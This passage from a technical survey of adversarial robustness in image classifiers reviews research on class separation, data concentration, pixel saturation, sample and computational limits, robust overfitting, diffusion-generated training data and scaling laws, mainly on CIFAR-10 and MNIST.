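If we generated 50,000 images of static, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and gave each one of ten labels at random, about 1.1 billion pairs would have different labels. Two of these images are close in the l_infinity norm only if all 3,072 of their values are close, so even the closest differently labelled pair would be about 0.92 apart, more than four times the CIFAR-10 figure.

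This data set easily passes the distance test, and a classifier could memorise the sample and be robust on all of it. But no classifier could label new static better than chance. The ten classes occupy exactly the same region, so the true distance between them is zero.

More data would not expose the problem. The chance that two static images lie within 16/255 of each other is about 10^−2812, so it would take roughly 10^1400 images to expect one such pair. Close pairs should be much easier to find among photographs, which are far less spread out than static. But the example shows that a lack of close pairs in a sample is weak evidence of a gap between the classes, and adding images can only reduce the smallest distance found.

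Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about full distributions and that they measured only samples. They argue that close pairs from different classes, if they exist, are too rare to affect accuracy on the test sets. They still have to assume that the data sets represent the whole distribution well to conclude that a robust classifier exists for it.

The same difficulty affects the transport bound of Bhagoji and colleagues, which depends on how much of one class can be paired with images from another class whose balls overlap theirs. No two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are within 0.212 of each other, so the bound computed from those images is zero for every l_infinity budget below 0.106, including 8/255. Yang and colleagues take this zero as further evidence against an unavoidable trade-off, but the same calculation also gives zero on a sample of static randomly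 labelled as two classes, where the true minimum error is 50%.

### Measuring concentration

A third approach does not use distances between individual images. The impossibility theorems that start from a classifier's error rate apply to photographs only if every region whose probability equals that rate has most images close to it.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for the region with the smallest ε-expansion among those that hold at least a share α of the images. A classifier that was wrong everywhere in that region and nowhere else would be the most robust possible with an error rate of α.

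Searching all regions is impossible, so for l_infinity attacks they considered only regions outside a set of boxes. Their algorithm finds the images in the most crowded parts of the data, sorts them into clusters and covers each cluster with a box. The error region is everything more than ε from the boxes. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of boxes and the sample size grow together.

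On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mahloujifar and colleagues found a region that held 5.94% of test images before expansion and 18.13% after. They also compared their regions with the networks of Mądry and colleagues at similar error rates. For CIFAR-10, the expanded region held 29.2% of images, while attacks fooled the network on 53.0%. For MNIST at 0.3, the figures were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that the MNIST network was already near its limit.

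That conclusion did not last, because a better search could find a region that expands less. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. A half-space contains every image whose score w·x is on one side of a threshold, such as the darkest 5% of images. An l_infinity attack can shift that score by up to ε‖w‖_1. The best half-space therefore combines a small ‖w‖_1 with a direction w along which images vary a lot, so that few images are just outside it. Prescott and colleagues looked for such directions among the principal components and modified versions of them.

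| Data and budget | Boxes: region | Boxes: after expansion | Half-space: region | Half-space: after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 784 values, ε = 1 | 6.21% | 89.75% | 5.20% | 26.37% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% | 5.22% | 6.28% |

The Gaussian row is a check on the two searches, because the correct answer for a region of 5% is known to be 25.95%. The half-space search nearly matches it, while the box search is far off. For CIFAR-10, the half-space result implies that concentration alone would allow a classifier with about 5% errors to have 93.7% robust accuracy. The MNIST network is well short of its limit.

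The half-space measurements are the most reliable of the geometric measurements. Whether an image lies in a half-space, or within ε of it, depends only on its score w·x, so high dimension does not distort the measurement as it distorts volumes and nearest-neighbour distances. Prescott and colleagues chose the half-space using half of the images and measured it on the other half. Repeating this with different splits changed the CIFAR-10 figure for the expanded half-space by only about 0.1 points.

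### Where would a real classifier make its errors?

The half-space result is weak because it ignores the labels, so shuffling them would not change the estimate. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two Gaussian classes. The region that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one class, well away from the other. The points there are the easiest to classify, so no sensible classifier would get exactly those wrong.

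Zhang and Evans therefore required the error region to contain ambiguous images. They measured ambiguity with CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that many people gave to each CIFAR-10 test image. The label uncertainty of an image is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. If the official label is "cat", an image that 90% of people call "cat" and 10% call "dog" scores 0.2, and an image that 20% call "cat" and 80% call "dog" scores 1.6. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1. The images that the best robust networks misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, so Zhang and Evans searched only for regions with an average of at least 0.17.

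At a perturbation size of 8/255, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82% for a classifier with 8% clean errors. The best network at the time reached 66%. The strongest networks now reach about 75%, but they make fewer clean errors, which raises the limit.

The 82% is not a firm upper limit, because a better search could find a region that meets the label requirement and expands less, and a future classifier might make its mistakes on different images. Part of the difference between the 90% and the 82% may be due to the search method, since the 90% comes from half-spaces and the 82% from unions of small cubes. Within the cube search, though, the label requirement did lower the estimate.

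Zhang and Evans suggest that images with uncertain labels may explain the vulnerability of robust networks better than concentration does, but one of their experiments indicates that the effect is small. When they let a robust network skip the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The skipped images therefore accounted for only about 170 of roughly 4,050 failures. The other failures were on images with a label uncertainty of 0.7 or less.

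### What is measured and what is assumed

CIFAR-10 and MNIST have low measured concentration, so the argument that infers the impossibility of robustness from a classifier's error rate does not apply to them. Localisation is also well supported for the three collections in the 2026 study, although the exact rates depend on the augmentation. Neither property guarantees that a robust classifier exists.

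A gap between the classes would guarantee it, but only the gap between labelled samples has been measured. The case for a gap between the classes themselves is still Pal and colleagues' argument from human perception, which can be made more exact for a budget of 8/255. If clear pictures of a cat and a dog were within 16/255 of each other in every value, the picture halfway between them would be within 8/255 of both. People would not see that picture as both a cat and a dog, so a change of at most 8/255 would have altered what they saw, which almost never happens in practice. This is a good reason to believe in the gap at that budget, but the gap is still an assumption, because nobody can search the ball around a photograph for the change that would most confuse a person, as PGD does for a network.

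## Does changing the data change how well adversarial training works?

Measuring natural images can show that robustness and a certain geometry occur together, but not that one causes the other. A more direct test is to modify the images, repeat adversarial training on them, and see whether robust accuracy changes. Researchers have done this with digits and photographs, and with artificial images whose geometry they chose.

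### Why black and white pixels help on MNIST

Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1, an attack with the usual l_infinity budget of 0.3 could raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7. A classifier that first rounded each pixel at a threshold of 0.5 would recover the original image, so its robust accuracy would equal its clean accuracy. But real MNIST digits also have grey pixels along the edges of strokes, and an attacker can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold.

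Adversarial training produces a similar trick on its own. The threshold filters in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues remove changes to dark pixels but not to white ones, because a filter's output keeps rising with brightness once a pixel is above the threshold. Later layers could remove both by subtracting one filter's output from another's. For example, ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7) is 0 for pixel values up to 0.3 and 0.4 for values of 0.7 or more.

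The last layer also changed. Its bias terms, which favor some digits over others regardless of the input, are far from uniform and very similar in two networks that started from different random weights. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack and that the networks learned to predict those digits less readily.

### Smoothing digits and saturating photographs

If MNIST is easy because its pixels are black and white, adding grey should make it harder, and removing grey from CIFAR-10 should make it easier. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tried both. They smoothed digits by computing the average of the s × s pixels around each pixel and using it wherever it was brighter than the original, which puts a grey fringe around each stroke. They also rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 to make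 a binarised MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used a saturation formula that pushes values away from mid-grey:

x̂ = ½ + ½ × sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image does not change, and at p = ∞ every pixel value becomes 0 or 1. At p = 16, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91. Images at this setting look harsh but still show the same things.

For each version of the data, they trained new networks and tested them on that same version, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

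| Data | Standard training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
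| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original CIFAR-10 and p = 16, the accuracy of standard training falls by only 2 points, while robust accuracy nearly doubles to 79.4%. That is higher than the best result on ordinary CIFAR-10, about 75%, even though the network was fairly small and trained without extra images. However, it was measured with ten-step PGD, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. On binarised MNIST, Ding and colleagues used a certified training method to obtain a network whose robust error is provably at most 3.00%. On the original digits, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.70%.

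They also give a theoretical example in which robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy stays the same. When the images are uniform random noise and the first value alone decides the label, an attack of size ε = 8/255 succeeds on only about 6% of them. A reversible transformation of the images then makes the label depend on whether the average of all d values is above 0.5. The best classifier still makes no errors on unattacked images, but attacks now succeed on at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) of them, which is 92% for images of CIFAR-10's size.

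### Why does contrast help?

Saturation might raise robust accuracy by leaving the attacker less room. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel that is already at 0 can only go up. Full saturation shrinks the average volume available to the attacker on CIFAR-10 by a factor of about 2^2988. Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by letting PGD push pixel values outside this range. Robust accuracy fell only from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images and from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated ones, so they rejected the explanation.

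Another possible explanation is the distance between classes, which Ding and colleagues measured as an average l_2 distance between an image and its nearest neighbours with other labels. This distance rises with saturation, and robust accuracy mostly rises with it. But they also produced data sets with equal class distances and different robust accuracies. Digits smoothed with s = 3 have a class distance of 7.12 and a robust accuracy of 91.3%. Reducing the contrast of the original digits by 3%, or of the binarised digits by 18%, gives the same distance, but robust accuracy is 94.6% and 98.6% respectively. Ding and colleagues concluded that they did not yet have a full explanation.

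Thresholding explains much of what the distance between classes does not. In the binarised digits with reduced contrast, every pixel is at 0.09 or 0.91, so a change of 0.3 still cannot move it past 0.5. The smoothed digits have grey edges, where an attacker can push pixels to either side of 0.5.

The same arithmetic works for CIFAR-10. The two 8-bit values closest to mid-grey, 127/255 and 128/255, are normally 1/255 apart. Saturation at p = 8 moves them 64/255 apart, too far for an attacker with a budget of 8/255 to push either across the middle. Rounding each pixel value to 0 or 1 would therefore recover the fully binarised image whatever the attacker did. Standard training on binarised images gives 80.3% accuracy, so a robust accuracy of 80.3% is possible at every level from p = 8 upwards, and PGD training comes within about 2 points of it. Saturation also squeezes the other shades together.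 At p = 16, all values above 0.6 end up between 0.91 and 1, where an attack can obscure many of the differences between them. This probably explains why the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained networks drops to about 80% too.

At p = 4, the two middle values are 0.0626 apart, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can just close that gap. If the budget were 7.98/255, rounding would again recover the binarised image and guarantee 80.3%. PGD training reached only 64.0%, 16 points below an easily described classifier that the data allowed.

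Part of the improvement from saturation comes from better generalisation. On the original CIFAR-10, the network had 90.3% robust accuracy on its training images and 43.2% on test images. With saturation at p = 16, these rose to 99.9% and 79.4%. Ding and colleagues also trained a network one-sixteenth as wide, which was too small to overfit. Saturation at p = 16 still raised its robust test accuracy from 35.0% to 65.0%.

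The effect also appears on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. PGD training gave 65.3% robust accuracy on the original pictures and 86.6% after an edge detector turned them into black and white outlines, even though standard training did worse on the outlines (88.3% against 92.7%).

Ordinary photographs lack this gap in the middle of their pixel values, so thresholding cannot explain the robustness that adversarial training achieves on them. Still, brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera exposure might, barely affected standard training but caused large differences in robust accuracy. This is probably because a fixed budget of 8/255 is a bigger change relative to the picture where the contrast is lower.

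### Enlarging images without adding anything

Researchers can also change the number of dimensions while keeping the picture the same. Shafahi and colleagues did this by replacing each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Their Theorem 5 concerns the best robustness that any classifier could have. Suppose that, for every possible classifier of the original digits, at least a share q of a class has an adversarial example within an l_2 distance ε. Then for every classifier of the enlarged digits, at least a share q has one within bε. The converse also holds. The proof converts each kind of classifier into the other:

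1. Any classifier of large digits can classify small ones if we enlarge them first. A perturbation of length ε then becomes one of length bε, because each entry appears b² times. If an attack fools the combined classifier at ε, it fools the large-digit classifier at bε.
2. Any classifier of small digits can classify large ones if we first average each block. Averaging divides the length of a perturbation by at least b. If an attack fools the combined classifier at bε, it fools the small-digit classifier at ε.

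A perturbation of length bε in the larger image makes the same average change per pixel as one of length ε in the smaller image, so enlarging the image does not change the limit. Even so, standard training produced networks that were much easier to fool on larger digits. Adversarially trained networks matched the theorem's result for the best classifiers. The network for 112 × 112 digits withstood about twice the l_2 perturbation that the 56 × 56 network did, and the 56 × 56 network withstood twice as much as the 28 × 28 network.

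This leads Shafahi and colleagues to suspect that the trained networks are close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for that, because any network that effectively averages each block before classifying would show the same doubling, even if it were far from the limit.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels across. After standard training, clean accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability grew with √d, where d is the number of input values. They attribute this to the networks' starting weights. To keep signals at a steady size, designers give a unit with d inputs random starting weights of about 1/√d. An l_infinity attacker can change every input by ε, so the effects add up to about ε√d, as with a linear classifier. The proof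 covers only untrained networks, but the pattern persisted after standard training. With PGD training, networks for all the image sizes offered the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability, as if they had first shrunk the images back to their original size. The attacks in this experiment were very small, about 0.2/255 per value.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that attackers can exploit unused directions, meaning those in which the data do not vary. The theorem covers two-layer networks with standard training, on clusters of data that each vary in only a few directions. As the number of unused directions grows, the l_infinity change needed to fool the network shrinks towards zero. Real image data also vary locally in few directions. The paper estimates this number, called the intrinsic dimension,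 at 13 to 38 for MNIST, which has 784 pixels, and at 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values, depending on the method. Weights along unused directions contribute only a constant on ordinary data, so standard training does not remove them, but an attacker can move the input along those directions. In an enlarged digit, the unused directions are differences between pixels in the same block. PGD perturbs the image along them during training, so the network's sensitivity to them raises the training loss.

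Enlarging an image by copying pixels doesn't add detail the way a sharper photograph does. The evidence on real high-resolution images conflicts. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that PGD training gave a better trade-off on 256 × 256 ImageNet images than on smaller copies of them, whereas Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks were easier at higher resolution.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class data sets of nearly equal dimension, MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (3,136 values) and CIFAR-10 (3,072 values). The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attribute it to the greater complexity of photographs, whose classes are more spread out. But photographs also differ from digits in contrast, which has a large effect by itself, and in how well robustness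 carries over to new images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that robust test error stays close to training error on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

### Artificial faces with a known best classifier

In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) generated their own images because nobody knows how robust the best classifier would be on real photographs. They fitted a statistical model to each of two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and drew new training and test images from these models. Each model describes its class as a collection of thin, flat sheets in pixel space. Since the models' densities have formulas, they could compute the most accurate classifier possible, which picks the class with the higher density. They made 12 such tasks from faces and 3 from digits.

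The next experiment compared two versions of the data with different geometry. In the symmetric version, all the sheets are equally thin. As their thickness goes to zero, the best classifier withstands almost any l_2 perturbation shorter than half the smallest distance between sheets of different classes, whatever the number of dimensions. In the asymmetric version, each class also has one broad component that extends far beyond the sheets. A small step off a thin sheet sharply lowers that sheet's density, so the broad components then decide the label. For telling male from female faces, the average perturbation needed to fool the best classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric version, which is clearly visible, and 0.9 in the asymmetric version, which is almost invisible.

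Even with a favourable geometry, standard training produced convolutional networks that were accurate but fragile on all 15 symmetric tasks. In the smiling task, the perturbation needed to fool the network averaged 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the best classifier. Wider and deeper networks did no better, nor did networks trained on up to a million images. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, an older method that judges an image by its distance from stored training examples, reached 2.23 on the same data.

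These faces are blurry and each task has only two classes, so the exact figures may not carry over to photographs. But the tasks separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, which experiments on CIFAR-10 cannot do. When Richardson and Weiss trained the convolutional networks adversarially with TRADES, the networks showed a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even though the support vector machine was both accurate and robust on the same images.

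## If a robust classifier exists, why is it hard to learn?

On Richardson and Weiss's artificial faces, standard training missed robust classifiers that provably existed. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known method leaves classifiers vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
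3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

The geometric conditions of Pal and colleagues concern only whether a robust classifier exists. Theorists have constructed tasks where one certainly exists, but learners lack the data or computation to find it.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ + σg. Here θ is a fixed vector of length √d that the learner does not know, and g is standard normal noise in d dimensions.

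Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. Someone who knew θ could classify by the sign of θ·x. For an input with label +1, this score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 600. An l_infinity attacker with a budget of 0.5 can lower the score by at most 5,000. The average is then still more than eight standard deviations above zero, so a robust classifier exists.

A learner with a single example can use w = yx in place of θ. The score w·x still averages about 10,000 for label +1, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the prediction is right 99.7% of the time. But w contains the noise of that one example, so its typical entry has size nearly 5 instead of 1. An attacker can therefore shift the score by ε‖w‖_1, or about 24,000, which makes almost every input vulnerable.

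Averaging yx over n examples divides the noise in w by √n. In this case, about 15 examples bring robust accuracy to 99%. With a million dimensions and σ = 19, one example gives 99.7% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes about 90 examples. In general, one example is enough for clean accuracy as long as σ² is at most a constant times √d. At that noise level, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d.

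Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no cleverer learner can do much better:

1. Suppose that θ is itself random. After n examples, the learner's best description of a new input with label +1 is a Gaussian centred on some point z. For label −1 it is the same Gaussian centred on −z.
2. The attacker subtracts z from inputs with label +1 and adds z to inputs with label −1. Both classes now follow the same distribution.
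3. No rule can tell them apart, so the learner is wrong half the time.
4. The attack stays within the budget if no entry of z exceeds ε. This is very likely as long as n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d.

The logarithm and the constant make this limit much weaker than the averaging rule suggests. In the million-dimensional case, it shows that every learner stays close to chance with three training examples, but it does not rule out success with ten.

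The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with values of exactly +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each value needed only one example for any budget below 1. A fixed thresholding layer also reduced the number of MNIST digits needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### No Free Robustness

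Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a case where the amount of extra data needed grows exponentially with the dimension. In their version for a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 23 values. The first 22 are +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary table φ assigns a label to each of the 2^22 (about 4.2 million) combinations. The last value is δ times the label, for some tiny δ.

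- A classifier that knows φ can round the first 22 values and look up the label. It makes no errors, and no perturbation smaller than 1 can fool it.
- A classifier that uses the sign of the last value has 100% clean accuracy on every such task, without even needing training data.
- An attacker with a budget of δ can set the last value to zero. A learner must then know φ, but the training set covers at most 1.2% of the table. For the other combinations any guess is right half the time, so robust accuracy averages at most 50.6% over all possible tables.

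The "No Free Robustness" theorem extends this to any sample size n. With ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 dimensions, every learner averages below 51%.

These data are highly localised and well separated by the standards of Pal and colleagues. Each class is a finite set of points, so it has no volume, and points with different labels are at least 2 apart. Localisation and class separation therefore guarantee that a robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from a realistic amount of data.

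Prach and Lampert also prove that a number of examples exponential in the data's dimension is always enough. If some classifier is robust to l_infinity changes of size δ on data in the d-dimensional unit cube, then nearest-neighbour classification has 99% robust accuracy at δ/2 after 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples. For robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this bound is more than 10^3700 images.

Photographs are much more regular than a random table, but Prach and Lampert found some resemblance between the two. They removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance, and a standard network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained. An attacker can easily erase a signal that small. They also trained networks whose output cannot change faster than the input, which makes l_2 robustness easy to certify. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised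 certified accuracy by about 5 points. These networks could fit the whole training set robustly, so capacity did not limit them.

Bubeck and colleagues are more optimistic about how much data is needed. If one of M candidate classifiers is robust, a learner can find one that is nearly as robust by testing them all on a number of examples proportional to log M. For the Gaussian task, M is about 2^d, so roughly d examples suffice. This does not contradict No Free Robustness, where M is 2 to the power 2^22, so log M is in the millions. The disagreement is about which kind of task image recognition resembles. Bubeck and colleagues argue that M is manageable if a neural network of moderate size could generate examples of each class.

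### When the obstacle is computation

Testing every candidate classifier can take exponential time, even with few examples. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task and proved that a large class of algorithms can't solve it much faster. They used the statistical query model, in which a learner chooses a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average over the data, up to a small error, without seeing individual examples. Gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples.

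The task starts with Gaussian noise and places two well-separated distributions inside a random subspace. These distributions match a Gaussian in many of their moments (averages of powers), so simple averages hardly distinguish the classes unless the learner knows the subspace. A polynomial number of examples contains enough information to find a classifier that withstands large perturbations, and a simple linear rule is accurate on unaltered inputs. But any statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries to become robust even to small perturbations.

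The proof covers only algorithms that work by statistical queries, which excludes nearest-neighbour classification, although Bubeck and colleagues expect that to fail too. A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), removes this restriction by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. The robust classifier in that version tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves.

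Both tasks are artificial, and nobody has shown that photographs are similarly hard. PGD training is a form of gradient descent, so it should do hardly better than guessing on the constructed tasks, yet the best networks it has produced classify about three-quarters of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Does robustness need a very large network?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a lower bound on network size. Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters, but they prove that fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of l_2 distance. For a model with p parameters, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the law is

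L ≥ √(nd/p)

The argument starts with a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and inputs labeled +1 or −1 at random. Concentration of measure keeps the function's values close to their average, so they cannot often be near both +1 and −1. The function is near at least one of these labels with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), and it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so for one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

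The law assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the network fits them more closely than the noise level, and that its weights are not extremely large. It also assumes isoperimetry, the same strong concentration that the impossibility theorems rely on, although a mixture of concentrated distributions is enough. Prescott and colleagues found little concentration in CIFAR-10. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. If the impossibility theorems don't apply to natural images because the images are not concentrated, this law may not apply to them either.

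Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments in a passage they call highly speculative. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If d is the number of directions in which digits actually vary, between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet it predicts 10 to 100 billion, more than any robust network had at the time. But a vision transformer with only about a billion parameters has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, so size was not the only limit on earlier networks.

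The law also concerns training error and smoothness, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between these "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer. It proves that a sufficiently smooth function that fits noisy labels too closely must have a higher robust error on new data than on its training data. For arbitrary distributions, the analysis gives a Lipschitz constant that grows at least like n^(1/d). With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (n) and 3,072 values per image (d), n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so the bound is weak in practice.

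The law applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training labels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training early, which was already known to help.

### Robust overfitting

In standard training, running for longer rarely hurts test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training is different. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell for the rest of the run, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The same thing happened on other data sets under l_infinity attacks:

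| Data and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This changes how to interpret earlier comparisons between methods. The reported robust accuracy of TRADES was 56.6% under PGD attack, far above that of the original PGD training, but it came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, matched the reported TRADES result. They chose that point using the test images, so the figures in the middle column are slightly optimistic.

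Larger networks did better overall but overfitted in the same way. Penalties on the weights and standard data augmentation, such as masking parts of an image or blending two images, worked no better than stopping training early. Only adding unlabelled images improved on early stopping, and only sometimes.

### More images, real and generated

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that the extra examples that robust learning requires in the Gaussian model do not need labels. A few labelled examples are enough to train an accurate classifier, which can then label the rest well enough to train a robust one.

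They did the same with photographs, using a standard network to select and label 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and then training on all the data with TRADES. Accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Without adversarial training, the same extra images gave 0% robust accuracy. On SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, discarding those labels lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, so most of the benefit came from the images rather than their labels.

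The supply of suitable images is limited. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the number of additional images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 percentage points, but increasing it to a million brought no further gain, because the extra images were less likely to belong to a CIFAR-10 class.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can supply as many as needed. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a WideResNet-28-10 with different numbers of generated images and the same amount of computation:

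| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | At the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

All these figures are under AutoAttack. Robust overfitting disappears at about 500,000 images. Benefiting from more images requires a larger network and longer training. Wang and colleagues used both and reached 70.69%. They also found that image quality matters, measuring it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect match. Training with a million images gave 57.8% at an FID of 35.5 and 63.4% at an FID of 1.8.

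The diffusion model learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Those images therefore contain enough information for about 70% robust accuracy, if the learner combines them with good assumptions about what pictures look like. A theorem about the number of examples that every learner needs cannot explain why earlier networks stopped at around 50%. They lacked a better way of using the data, an explanation closest to the fourth reason on Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's list.

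### Scaling laws

To find out how far this approach can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A is 6.69, and B and E depend on the FID. For perfect images, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. For the best generator, with an FID of 1.65, B is about 7.5 and E is about 0.56. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy under PGD, which tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

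The formula showed that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (some repeated), reached 73.71%.

| Case | Predicted loss | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
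| The best network, FID 1.65 | 0.70 | 74% |
| Unlimited size and data, FID 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 10^30 operations, perfect images | 0.49 | 89% |
| Unlimited size and data, perfect images | 0.48 | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations. That is roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

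Both numbers are long extrapolations. The 90% assumes a perfect image generator, and with the generators used in the experiments, the same formula levels off at 84%. A second formula, which fits the experiments about as well, gives E = 0.52 for perfect images, or about 87%. The 10^30 is about 700 million times the computation used for the best network, and the curve is so flat there that aiming one percentage point lower reduces the computation by a factor of about 300. The formula describes one type of network and one training method, so a better method could change its constants. Diffusion models are a reason to expect this, since they raised robust accuracy without any new photographs.

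Later progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. The vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues is only about 1.3 points more robust than the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

### Can people recognise the attacked images?

A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacks change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team labelled each image, then labelled the unaltered version.

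On average, they recognised about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the unaltered ones. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the predicted plateau, and estimate that roughly 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

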